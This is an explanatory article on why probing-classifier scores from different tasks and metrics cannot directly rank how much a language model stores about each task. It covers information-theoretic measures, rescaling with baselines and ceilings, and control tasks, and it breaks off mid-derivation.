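# Why probing scores cannot directly compare how much a model stores about different tasks

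## How probing works and why its scores are compared across tasks

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that uses the internal activity of a larger neural network to predict a property of the network's input, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the part of speech of a word. Researchers train the probe without changing the larger network. If the probe predicts well on new examples, they usually conclude that the network holds information about the property.

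*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the probing of language models as descended from a practice in neuroscience, where researchers apply linear classifiers to brain scans to find out what a brain represents at a given moment. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the first examples in language processing to 2015, when two groups predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The literature then grew quickly. For a benchmark built from probing tasks, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes*, searched the main language-processing conferences up to August 2023 and found 274 relevant studies, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 language models.

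When a model is probed on many tasks, it is natural to ask which one it stores most about, and to compare the probes' scores to find out. But a sentiment probe is scored by the percentage of labels it gets right, while a translation is usually scored by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference text, so it is unclear what a comparison between the two would mean.

### One experiment, step by step

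A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Meta's Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors holds 4,096 numbers. The vector that a model produces for an input at a given layer is called a representation of that input. The numbers in a representation have no labels, so researchers need a probe to interpret them.

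Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed a later Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, for sentiment. They kept the model's weights fixed and ran it on sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". For each sentence, they recorded the last token's vector at every layer. In this type of model, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence.

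Di Palma and colleagues trained twelve kinds of classifier as probes, using the recorded vectors and labels for 6,920 sentences. A linear support vector machine, one of the simplest, was among the most successful. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks which side of a threshold the sum falls on. The researchers then scored the probes on 1,821 sentences not used in training. Testing on new sentences matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise much of its training data. The linear probe did best at layer 14, where it labelled 95.3% of the test sentences correctly.

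The Emotion dataset labels each sentence with one of six emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, love, surprise). On this dataset, the same kind of probe on the same model's last token reached 68.9%, at layer 4. This score and the sentiment score are not enough to tell whether the model stores more about sentiment than about emotion. Random guessing would get about 50% on two equally common labels and 17% on six, and the two scores alone do not show how to allow for that difference.

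### What a score depends on

Belinkov's notation makes the moving parts visible. He writes f for the original model and D_O for the data that trained it. For an input x, f_l(x) is the representation at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a predicted property z, and D_P is the dataset of inputs and correct properties for training and testing g. What the experimenter reports is

PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P),

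a performance that belongs to the whole combination. Belinkov imagines an experiment that returns 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The number cannot answer by itself.

Real results show how far each part can move the score. The first three rows below come from *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), which used linear probes on several early language models, including ELMo and BERT, and on GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. The last row comes from Di Palma and colleagues, who also tried a longer vector that joins the mean, maximum and minimum over all tokens.

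| What changes | What stays the same | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| The probe | ELMo, finding grammatical errors | Linear 29.4; with one hidden layer 47.5 |
| The model | Linear probe, finding grammatical errors | GloVe 14.9; BERT large 46.5 |
| The probing dataset | ELMo, linear probe, part of speech | Penn Treebank 97.3; English Web Treebank 95.6 |
| The vector and layer | Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe, emotion | Last token 68.9; joined vector 86.9 |

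Swapping a linear probe for a slightly larger one gained 18 points on grammatical errors, with the ELMo representations untouched.

PERF also depends implicitly on the output metric, which is the rule that turns predictions into a score. Four metrics matter most for what follows.

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true positives that it finds), and "macro" F1 averages this over the labels.
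- R², for numerical properties, is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average, so that 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the average, and negative values are worse.
- BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

All four are in current use. For instance, *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses R² on held-out words to score linear probes for psycholinguistic features. BLEU is still standard for translation, although *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that word-overlap metrics of this kind agreed only weakly with human judgement in the studies it covered.

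The same predictions can look good on one metric and bad on another. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets and probed them for depth, the number of brackets open at each point. On strings unlike the training data, the probe's predictions correlated positively with the true depths, but R² was negative. This can happen because correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the true depths, while R² also depends on how far the predictions are from them. Suppose the true depths are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 11, 12 and 13. The correlation is 1, but the squared errors add up to 300, against 2 for guessing the average each time, so R² is 1 − 300/2 = −149.

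### Measuring in bits

Several proposals for comparing tasks use quantities from information theory that do not depend on the form of a task's answers. These quantities are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight, then places a coin heads up if the roll was even and tails up if it was odd. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about an outcome before any evidence is seen: H(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The coin's entropy is 1 bit, and the die's is log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits.

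Now an observer sees the coin and has to forecast the die. Three faces remain, equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Mutual information is the drop from one figure to the other:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h) = 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit.

Here z is the property to predict (the roll) and h is the evidence (the coin). In probing, h is the representation.

This calculation assumes an observer who knows the full rule linking coin and die. Cross-entropy also covers forecasters who don't. It is the average number of bits needed to encode the true outcomes using a forecaster's probabilities q, −Σ p(z) log₂ q(z). A forecaster who has partly learned the rule might, on seeing heads, give each even face a probability of 1/4 and each odd face 1/12, with the reverse for tails. The true face always gets probability 1/4, so the cross-entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the forecaster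 has gained 0.585 of the 1 bit available. A probe may also learn only part of the relationship between a representation and the outcomes, so the reduction in uncertainty it achieves is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the information the representation contains.

The example also shows that the same amount of information can give different accuracies on different tasks. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin and the die each hold 1 bit about the other. Yet someone who sees the coin guesses the die correctly 33% of the time, while someone who sees the die guesses the coin correctly 100% of the time.

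### Three things "stores information" can mean

Belinkov complains that probing papers have described what a good score shows as "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these words. Much of the confusion clears up when we distinguish between information the model contains, information a simple predictor can extract, and information the model uses.

Presence is the easiest standard to meet. A property is present if an observer with unlimited skill could learn something about it from the representation, and mutual information measures how much. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that probing should aim to estimate this quantity and should therefore always use the best probe available. They also reach the awkward conclusion that, under a mild assumption, the representations of a model such as BERT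 contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

Extractability is stricter because it limits the predictor. Liu and colleagues chose linear probes to find out what is easy to extract. As they point out, a low score can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak to extract it. In their results on grammatical errors, the probe seems to have been too weak, since a hidden layer raised the score from 29.4 to 47.5. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt and colleagues (2021) specify the family of functions the probe may come from and measure the information that family can use.

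*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that distinguish between a pattern of activations carrying information about a property and the system using that information to perform its task. A probe is trained after the fact and is not part of the model's own computation, so its score cannot show whether anything inside the model depends on the information it found.

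The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues are a clean test because the correct method is known. To close a bracket, a model has to find the most recent one still open. Probes could read depth from the representations, with a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task. When the researchers erased the directions that carried depth, accuracy on those versions did not drop. When they blocked the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. The depth information may still matter, because further interventions suggested that the same directions help to compute the attention link. Nobody could have learned any of this from the probe's score.

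Larger models show a similar gap. Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a linear truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into finer features. The features that weighed most in the probe overlapped only about 12% with those the model's answers were most sensitive to. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

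A low probing score also doesn't prove that a representation is irrelevant to behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer representations, yet swapping those representations between images changed the model's answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a probe with a high score may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

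Comparing how much a model stores about sentiment and about translation means comparing what information is present and how easily a probe can extract it. Testing whether the model uses that information would still require interventions like those just described, even if probing scores shared a common scale.

### The case against comparing scores

Researchers compare scores across tasks, sometimes without remarking on it. Liu and colleagues, for example, included a task that required a numerical judgement of whether an event had happened, and scored it by correlation. They multiplied the correlation by 100 so that results for every task would fall between 0 and 100, then averaged ten results per model, which put BERT large at 85.07 and ELMo at 81.58. Multiplying by 100 gives the scores a common range, but it does not make a point of correlation equivalent to a point on part-of-speech tagging.

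Waldis and colleagues scored linear probes on 208 datasets by macro F1 or correlation and found lower results for meaning, reasoning and discourse than for word forms and syntax. From these scores, they concluded that models "encode less information about functional phenomena", their term for the lower-scoring group. But in the same study, difficult datasets with many labels clustered around a score of 0.3 and easier two-label ones between 0.6 and 0.9, so the number of possible answers clearly has some effect on the score. They also compared their scores with a measure based on bits and found a moderate rank correlation (0.64), which gives their conclusion more support than the raw scores alone would.

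Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, object to this kind of comparison and propose a way round it. Their argument takes up only a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Researchers score probes with metrics that differ from task to task.
2. Scores from different metrics share no scale.
3. Probing scores therefore cannot rank the information that a model stores about tasks as unlike as sentiment analysis and translation.
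4. The similarity between two models' representations is a single measure that applies to every task, so comparing representations avoids the problem.

Zhao and colleagues make a milder claim, that differing metrics make it "challenging to directly compare" amounts of information. This warns against comparing raw scores but leaves open the possibility of correcting them. The stronger reading, that no ranking is possible, requires the first two steps to hold without exception, and both are disputed.

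Probing studies commonly use different metrics for different tasks, but they don't have to. Any probe that outputs probabilities can be scored in bits, whatever the labels are, and Pimentel and colleagues would say that bits are the proper unit. Translation is harder to score this way because its output is a whole sentence with many acceptable versions. The probing studies that Zhao and colleagues cite at this point in their paper predict grammatical and semantic labels, not translations, so the contrast between a sentiment probe and a translation probe is more of a thought experiment than a report of what those studies did.

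Another objection to the claim that scores share no scale is that one could be built, for example by placing each score between what a trivial guesser achieves and the best result thought attainable. Whether a position on such a scale reflects the quantity of information at all is disputed. The coin and die example also suggests that differing metrics are only part of the problem, since both guessing tasks used accuracy and the scores still misrepresented the amounts of information.

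The last step, comparing scores across tasks, is the most contested. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a copy of a model on one task and measure how closely the original's representations resemble the copy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 2, the similarity was high on sentiment analysis and low on translation, and they infer that the original already encodes sentiment well and translation poorly. Using the same formula for every task is not enough to justify this comparison, just as it would not be for accuracy. A given similarity would also have to represent the same amount of stored information in both tasks. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) gave two possible explanations for a low similarity in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, an earlier study of models trained on several domains of text. The model may lack the capacity to store what is specific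 to the domain, or it may handle the domain well without storing anything specific to it.

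## Why equal scores can mean unequal amounts of information

To compare how much a model stores about two tasks, a probing score would have to behave like a measure of length. Zero metres means no length. A metre on a road is as long as a metre on a table. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two things is longer. For probing scores, this gives three conditions:

- The zero means "no information", whatever the task.
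- The unit stands for the same amount of information on every task and at every point on the scale.
- The order survives harmless changes of metric. If one result beats another on one reasonable score, it also does so on the next.

Accuracy meets none of these conditions. F1, R² and correlation each fail at least the first two, and BLEU has extra problems because a sentence has many good translations.

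In the examples below, "information" means the mutual information between a probe's predictions and the true labels. The representation holds at least this much information about the labels.

### Three probes that score 90%

Suppose three probes each label 90% of their test examples correctly. The first chooses between two equally common labels and mislabels each equally often. The second chooses among ten equally common labels, and its errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong ones. The third chooses between two labels, one of which covers 90% of the examples, and always guesses that label.

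As with the coin and the die, the information is the entropy of the labels minus the uncertainty left after seeing the prediction.

Two balanced labels have an entropy of 1 bit. After the prediction, the predicted label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

With ten balanced labels, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.322 bits. The predicted label again has probability 0.9, but each of the other nine has probability 0.1/9, or about 0.0111. The remaining uncertainty is 0.137 − 0.1 log₂ 0.0111 = 0.137 + 0.649 = 0.786 bits.

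With the lopsided labels, the entropy is only 0.469 bits to begin with. The prediction never varies, so seeing it removes none of this.

| Task | Accuracy | Label entropy | Uncertainty left | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two balanced labels | 90% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 bits |
| Ten balanced labels | 90% | 3.322 | 0.786 | 2.536 bits |
| Two labels, split 90/10 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 bits |

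The ten-label probe conveys almost five times as much per example as the first probe, and the third conveys nothing.

Part of the problem is that the accuracy a probe can reach with no information differs between tasks. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) points out that a model whose input has no connection with the labels can do no better than the frequency of the most common label, which varies between datasets. Here it is 50%, 10% and 90%. Correcting for chance can align these baselines, but 0% accuracy doesn't mean zero information either. A probe that always picks the wrong one of two equally common labels conveys a full bit, because reversing its answers makes them all correct.

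A one-point gain in accuracy also represents different amounts of information at different scores. On two balanced labels with symmetric errors, going from 50% to 60% accuracy adds 0.03 bits, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.47. *skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for Slovak, describes a similar problem with F1. One more point removes about 20% of the remaining error on a grammar task where models should score above 95, but 3% or 4% on question answering, where scores are around 75.

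A probe with higher accuracy can also convey less information on a single dataset. If 100 of 1,000 examples have a rare label, a probe that always guesses the common label is 90% accurate but conveys no information about the label. A second probe that flags all 100 rare examples, plus 120 common ones by mistake, is 88% accurate but conveys 0.25 bits per example. Macro F1 ranks the second probe higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.47 for the first.

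### What accuracy does guarantee

Accuracy is not unrelated to information. In the early 1950s, Robert Fano derived an inequality that connects the two. Let e be the probe's error rate, K the number of labels, z the true label and ẑ the predicted one. Then

H(z | ẑ) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of an event with probability e.

This follows from counting the bits needed to tell the true label to someone who already has the prediction. Saying whether the prediction is right takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, saying which of the other K − 1 labels is correct takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. The remaining uncertainty about the label therefore can't exceed h(e) + e log₂(K − 1) bits.

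Subtracting both sides from the label entropy turns this into a minimum for the information:

I(z; ẑ) ≥ H(z) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1).

The three probes above convey exactly the minimum, which is 0.531, 2.536 and 0 bits respectively. Even this minimum depends on the label entropy and the number of labels, so it cannot be calculated from accuracy alone.

The actual amount can be higher. Suppose the first probe labels every positive example correctly but mistakes 20% of the negatives for positives. Its accuracy is still 90%, but the information rises from 0.53 to 0.61 bits because a "negative" prediction is now always correct. With ten balanced labels, a probe that always gets nine right and always mistakes the tenth for the ninth also scores 90%, but it conveys 3.12 bits instead of 2.54.

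Accuracy also leaves out the probe's confidence. Suppose a probe for two equally common labels gives the correct label a probability of 100% on 80% of examples, and gives each label 50% on the rest. Guessing on the rest brings its overall accuracy to 90%. Its probabilities provide an average of 0.8 bits of information about the label per example.

Ethayarajh and colleagues observed an effect of this kind when they trained four language models for ten rounds on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The probability the models gave to the correct label fell long before their accuracy did. By the last round, the estimated information in bits was at its lowest point for all four models, while test accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

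### F1, R² and correlation

F1 combines precision and recall, and precision depends on how common the positive label is. Suppose a probe finds 90% of positive examples and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones. The table shows how its F1 varies when only the share of positive examples changes.

| Share of positives | F1 of the probe | F1 from flagging everything | Information from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
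| 50% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.53 bits |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.21 bits |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 bits |

A probe that flags every example conveys no information, but it has an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data. When positives are rare, the real probe conveys 0.21 bits but has a lower F1 of 0.64.

The same predictions can also get different F1 scores, depending on whether and how F1 is averaged over the labels. With 10% positives, the probe's F1 is 0.64 for the positive label alone, 0.79 as a macro average over both labels, and 0.91 as an average weighted by label frequency.

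*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) compares metrics of this kind and finds that label frequency strongly affects both accuracy and weighted F1, and that an extra error can raise weighted F1. Macro recall is the share of each label's examples that the probe classifies correctly, averaged over the labels. It weights all labels equally and does not change with their frequency. For the probe in the table, it is 0.90 in every row. But the information per example falls as positives become rare, and a metric that does not depend on frequency cannot reflect that drop.

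R² also depends on the sample, because it measures the probe's errors relative to the spread of the labels. Suppose a probe predicts sentence length with an error variance of 1. On a sample whose lengths have a variance of 4, R² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. On a more uniform sample with a variance of 2, the same probe on the same model, with the same error variance, has an R² of 1 − 1/2 = 0.50.

R² converts directly into bits in one special case, when the predictions and labels follow a joint normal distribution and the predictions need no further adjustment. The information is then −½ log₂(1 − R²), which gives 1 bit and 0.5 bits for the two samples. The lower score reflects a real difference, because there is less to find out about lengths when they vary less. In this case, equal R² values mean equal information, while equal accuracies don't guarantee this. But similar increases in R² can still add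 different amounts of information. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 0.5 bits, and going from 0.75 to 0.99 adds 2.3.

Outside this case, R² can be very low even when the predictions carry plenty of information. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each token's frequency. These values averaged −6.93, but the probe's constant term could move only about 1.5 during training, so the predictions stayed far from the right level. For the smaller of their two models, R² was −2.99. It rose to 0.83 when they subtracted the average from the labels before training, while the correlation between predictions and labels barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.93.

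Correlation was steady because, as in the bracket-depth example, it doesn't change when every prediction is too high or too low by the same amount. It isn't affected by errors of scale either, so a probe that predicts 10, 20 and 30 for true values of 1, 2 and 3 still gets a perfect correlation of 1. Someone who knew the scale was off by a factor of ten could recover every value, so correlation better reflects the information here, even though the predictions are useless without that correction.

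However, a probe's outputs can be informative even when their correlation with the true values is zero. If a probe outputs −1, 0 and 1 where the true values are 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero, but each output determines the true value exactly.

### One model, many tasks

Wang and colleagues' study shows how researchers handle such differences. They probed two open language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during training, using twelve tasks. They used accuracy to score the seven tasks whose answers are categories, such as part of speech or type of named entity. They used R² for the other five, whose answers are statistics about how often tokens occur alone or in sequence.

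Even among the seven tasks scored by accuracy, the amount of information a label can carry varies widely. The named-entity task has 3 labels, which can carry at most 1.58 bits, while the grammatical-relations task has 30, which can carry up to 4.91 bits. The choice of metric is also partly a matter of convention. The distance between a word and the word it depends on is a number, so the researchers could have used R², but they sorted the distances into nine bins and used accuracy.

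Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the smaller model stores similar amounts of information about parts of speech and token log-probabilities, although some of the scores are close. Part-of-speech probes had a median accuracy of 0.82 across training, and the best R² for predicting a token's log-probability from the token before it was 0.84 at the end of training.

The five R² tasks are ranked among themselves. In the larger model, the best R² for a token's log-probability given the two tokens before it was 0.76. This quantity is the sum of the log-probability given only the nearest token and what the token further back adds. When the researchers probed for the second part alone, R² was 0.18, so most of the high score for the sum must have come from the easier first part.

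The study compares all twelve tasks by when each score rises fastest during training, not by how high it gets. It tests whether a signal from the training process peaks before a property becomes easy to read. By the study's main definition of a peak, the signal peaked first on 11 of the 12 tasks in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

It is sensible to compare when scores rise fastest, because adding a constant to a score or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change that timing. A nonlinear change of metric still can. Suppose R² goes from 0 to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95 at evenly spaced checkpoints, rising fastest in the first interval. Under the formula for normal distributions, the same values are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.16 bits, which rise fastest in the last interval.

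*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mix of scores. The study probed chat models' representations of a prompt for features of the answer the model was about to write. It used correlation to score predictions of the answer's length and number of reasoning steps, and F1 to score predictions of four other properties, each with two, four or five balanced labels. The paper shows each F1 score beside its own random baseline.

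To compare the properties, Dong and colleagues looked at which layers gave the best scores and how large a probe had to be before its score levelled off. Probes for whether the model would answer correctly needed about 8 hidden units, those for length and reasoning steps about 16, and those for content, such as which animal a story would feature, about 32. The researchers conclude that the first kind of property is the most accessible. Because this conclusion is about how complex a probe must be, it does not require an F1 of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.6 to mean the same thing, but it does depend on where one judges each score to have levelled off.

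Changing the metric can reorder the results even among numerical tasks. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, probed one multilingual model for several measures of question complexity. On three of these measures, the probes had a lower squared error than any other method tried: 0.002 for the depth of the grammatical tree, 0.004 for the number of tokens and 0.016 for a combined complexity score. The researchers also calculated how far the error fell relative to a probe trained on shuffled labels. These reductions were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 respectively, which reverses the order. Each figure comes from the language with the best result, so the comparison is not clean, but it shows that a ranking of tasks can easily depend on the metric.

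Researchers could try to make probing scores comparable by giving every task the same metric and the same number of balanced labels. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) came close to doing this. Every task was to tell apart the two sentences in matched pairs, so chance accuracy was always 50%. The probes first passed a fixed accuracy threshold after 1,000 training steps for moral language, 2,000 for sentiment and 6,000 for grammatical errors.

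The moral pairs differed in one loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", so a probe could succeed by recognising vocabulary, and its success does not show that the model learned about morality before grammar. In a harder set, the moral difference depended on context, such as whether someone lied to protect a person or to humiliate them, and the probe did not pass the threshold until step 5,000. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the timing reflects how much individual words reveal the answer. A shared metric could not remove this effect, because it came from the datasets.

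### Comparing models on one task

Probing scores are often suitable for comparing models on a single task with a shared metric, which is arguably their main use. If two models are tested on the same examples, the label entropy and the score from guessing are the same for both, so they cancel out. If the labels are also balanced and the errors evenly spread, higher accuracy always means more information. However, knowing that model A beats model B on both sentiment and translation does not show which of the two tasks A stores more about.

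Researchers comparing models also need to treat them alike in other respects, particularly in how they train the probes. Wang and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on the same representations with different amounts of data. Median accuracy was 0.82 with the full training set, 0.80 with a quarter of it, 0.77 with a sixteenth and 0.72 with a sixty-fourth. If one model were probed with plenty of data and another with little, that difference alone could throw off the comparison by ten percentage points.

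Using identical settings for every model removes that unfairness, but a different choice of settings might still change which model scores highest. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested this in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* by probing seven systems that turn sentences into vectors on nine English tasks. They used four types of classifier and six training-set sizes between 2,000 and 100,000 examples, then checked how well the systems' scores agreed between each pair of settings.

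Results often stayed consistent when the amount of training data changed. For three of the four classifiers, the average correlation between results at different sizes was at least 0.8, although the worst pairs of sizes had correlations between 0.4 and 0.6. Changing the classifier mattered more. Logistic regression, a linear probe, agreed fairly well with a small neural network (0.79) but poorly with naive Bayes, a simpler probabilistic method (0.20). For some pairs of sizes, the correlation between logistic regression and naive Bayes was slightly negative.

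Eger and colleagues found the most stable results with logistic regression and 10,000 examples. Results were least stable with 2,000 and 100,000 examples, and 100,000 was the default in a widely used probing toolkit. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only seven systems, and the researchers counted the statistically weak ones as zero, which affects the averages. Even so, the disagreements are too large to ignore when two models have similar scores.

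This problem also affects more recent models. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) compares two sizes of the language model Qwen3 by probing them for language learners' proficiency, based on essays the learners wrote. Averaged over all layers and probes, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 8-billion one. But the linear regression probe had done unusually badly, and without it the larger model led by 0.002.

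Two models can get equal probing scores and still represent a property differently. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of one model on moral stories, on bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text unrelated to morality. The best probing accuracy for each copy was 0.74 or 0.75. But with random noise added to the representations, the probes failed at lower noise levels, on average, for the copy trained on bare statements. Resistance to noise depends on how widely the representation separates the two classes and how often it repeats the distinction, so it doesn't measure the amount of information.

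## Rescaling scores with baselines and ceilings

The simplest way to make scores from different tasks comparable is to measure each one against reference points for its own task. The score of 87.8 that Belinkov asks about would be high if guessing scored 20 and the best known system 90. It would be low if guessing scored 85 and the best system 99. Researchers call the lower reference point a baseline and the upper one a ceiling, and they can use the two to rescale a score:

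rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

A rescaled score of 0 means the probe did no better than the baseline, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. With the two pairs of reference points above, a raw score of 87.8 rescales to 0.97 and 0.20.

### Choosing the reference points

Belinkov describes six reference points that probing studies have used.

| Reference point | How researchers obtain it | What the gap to the probe's score reflects |
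|---|---|---|
| Majority class (baseline) | Always guess the most common label | Everything the probe learned from the representation |
| Static word vectors (baseline) | Train the same probe on vectors that ignore context | What context adds |
| Randomly initialised model (baseline) | Train the same probe on a network with random weights | What the model's training adds |
| Human performance (ceiling) | Have people do the task | How far the probe falls short of people |
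| State of the art (ceiling) | Take the best published result | How far it falls short of the best system |
| Dedicated model (ceiling) | Train a full network on the task | What the frozen representation or the probe lacks |

The choice of baseline can decide which task comes out ahead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed the first layer of ELMo and a baseline that passes ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network. For part of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo and 96.3% on the baseline, a difference of 0.9 points. For finding each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.7% on ELMo and 79.9% on the baseline, a difference of 9.8 points.

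Part of speech has the higher raw score, and it still scores higher after rescaling if the baseline is the most common tag. But with the stand-in as the baseline and 100 as the ceiling, part of speech rescales to 0.24 and grammatical heads to 0.49. ELMo's training added little to the tagging score because the word vectors were already nearly sufficient. Both orderings are correct, but they measure improvement over different baselines.

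If the ceiling is the state of the art, every rescaled score on a task falls when someone publishes a better system for it, although the probed model has not changed. Human performance can also serve as the ceiling, but it isn't a strict limit, since a probe can learn the habits of a dataset's annotators and predict their labels better than other people can.

### An example in which the order reverses

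Suppose researchers probe one model on two tasks and score both by accuracy.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 10 |
| Ceiling | 95 | 80 |
| Probe's score | 85 | 70 |
| Share of the distance from chance to 100 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of the distance from chance to the ceiling | 0.78 | 0.86 |

A has the higher raw score and covers a larger share of the distance to 100, but B covers a larger share of the distance to the ceiling.

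Using 100 as the upper end assumes that a perfect score is possible on both tasks. If a fifth of task B's labels are unpredictable, the rescaled score counts errors that no probe could have avoided. Using each task's ceiling instead requires an accurate estimate of it, and few ceilings are known to within five points. If A's ceiling were 90 instead of 95, A would rescale to 0.88 and again score higher than B.

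Both versions also count every point of accuracy equally, though a point can represent different amounts of information on different tasks. The chance levels in the example fit two balanced labels for task A and ten for task B. If the errors are evenly spread, the probe conveys 0.39 bits per example on task A and 1.49 on task B, almost four times as much. Neither way of rescaling shows a difference nearly that large.

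Rescaled scores can't rank tasks by quantity of information, partly because each score is a share of what is attainable on its task, not an amount. A perfect score on a task with two balanced labels rescales to 1 but conveys only 1 bit, less than the imperfect probe on task B conveys. Rescaled scores can still support claims that a probe found something beyond a given baseline, or that it missed much of what is attainable on a task.

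### Control tasks and selectivity

None of the baselines above measures how much of a score comes from the probe's ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang point out that a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input. They designed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise.

A control task keeps the real task's inputs and set of possible answers but replaces the correct answers with random ones. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, with common tags more likely. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so if "run" was assigned "adjective", it was labeled an adjective wherever it appeared. For grammatical heads, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which made its head always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

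A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its answer. The best attainable score is therefore roughly the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the others. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their results for ELMo's first layer include these:

| Task and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
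|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical heads, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The three part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest can memorise random tags nearly as well as it learns real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo stores. A common way to restrain a probe is dropout, which randomly switches off some of its inputs and units during training. Dropout did not reliably help here, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

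Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers of one model. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their tags without using any grammatical information. But with the bilinear probe for grammatical heads, selectivity was slightly lower on the second layer (6.2) than on the first (6.7).

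What the subtraction removes is easiest to see in bits. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, start from the fact that a probe's cross-entropy has three parts:

cross-entropy = H(z) − I(z; h) + D.

H(z) and I(z; h) are the label entropy and the mutual information, as before, and D is the number of bits the probe loses by predicting imperfectly. A low cross-entropy can mean that the representation is rich or that the probe is good. Write c for the random labels and D_c for the probe's loss on them. Subtracting the real task's cross-entropy from the control task's gives

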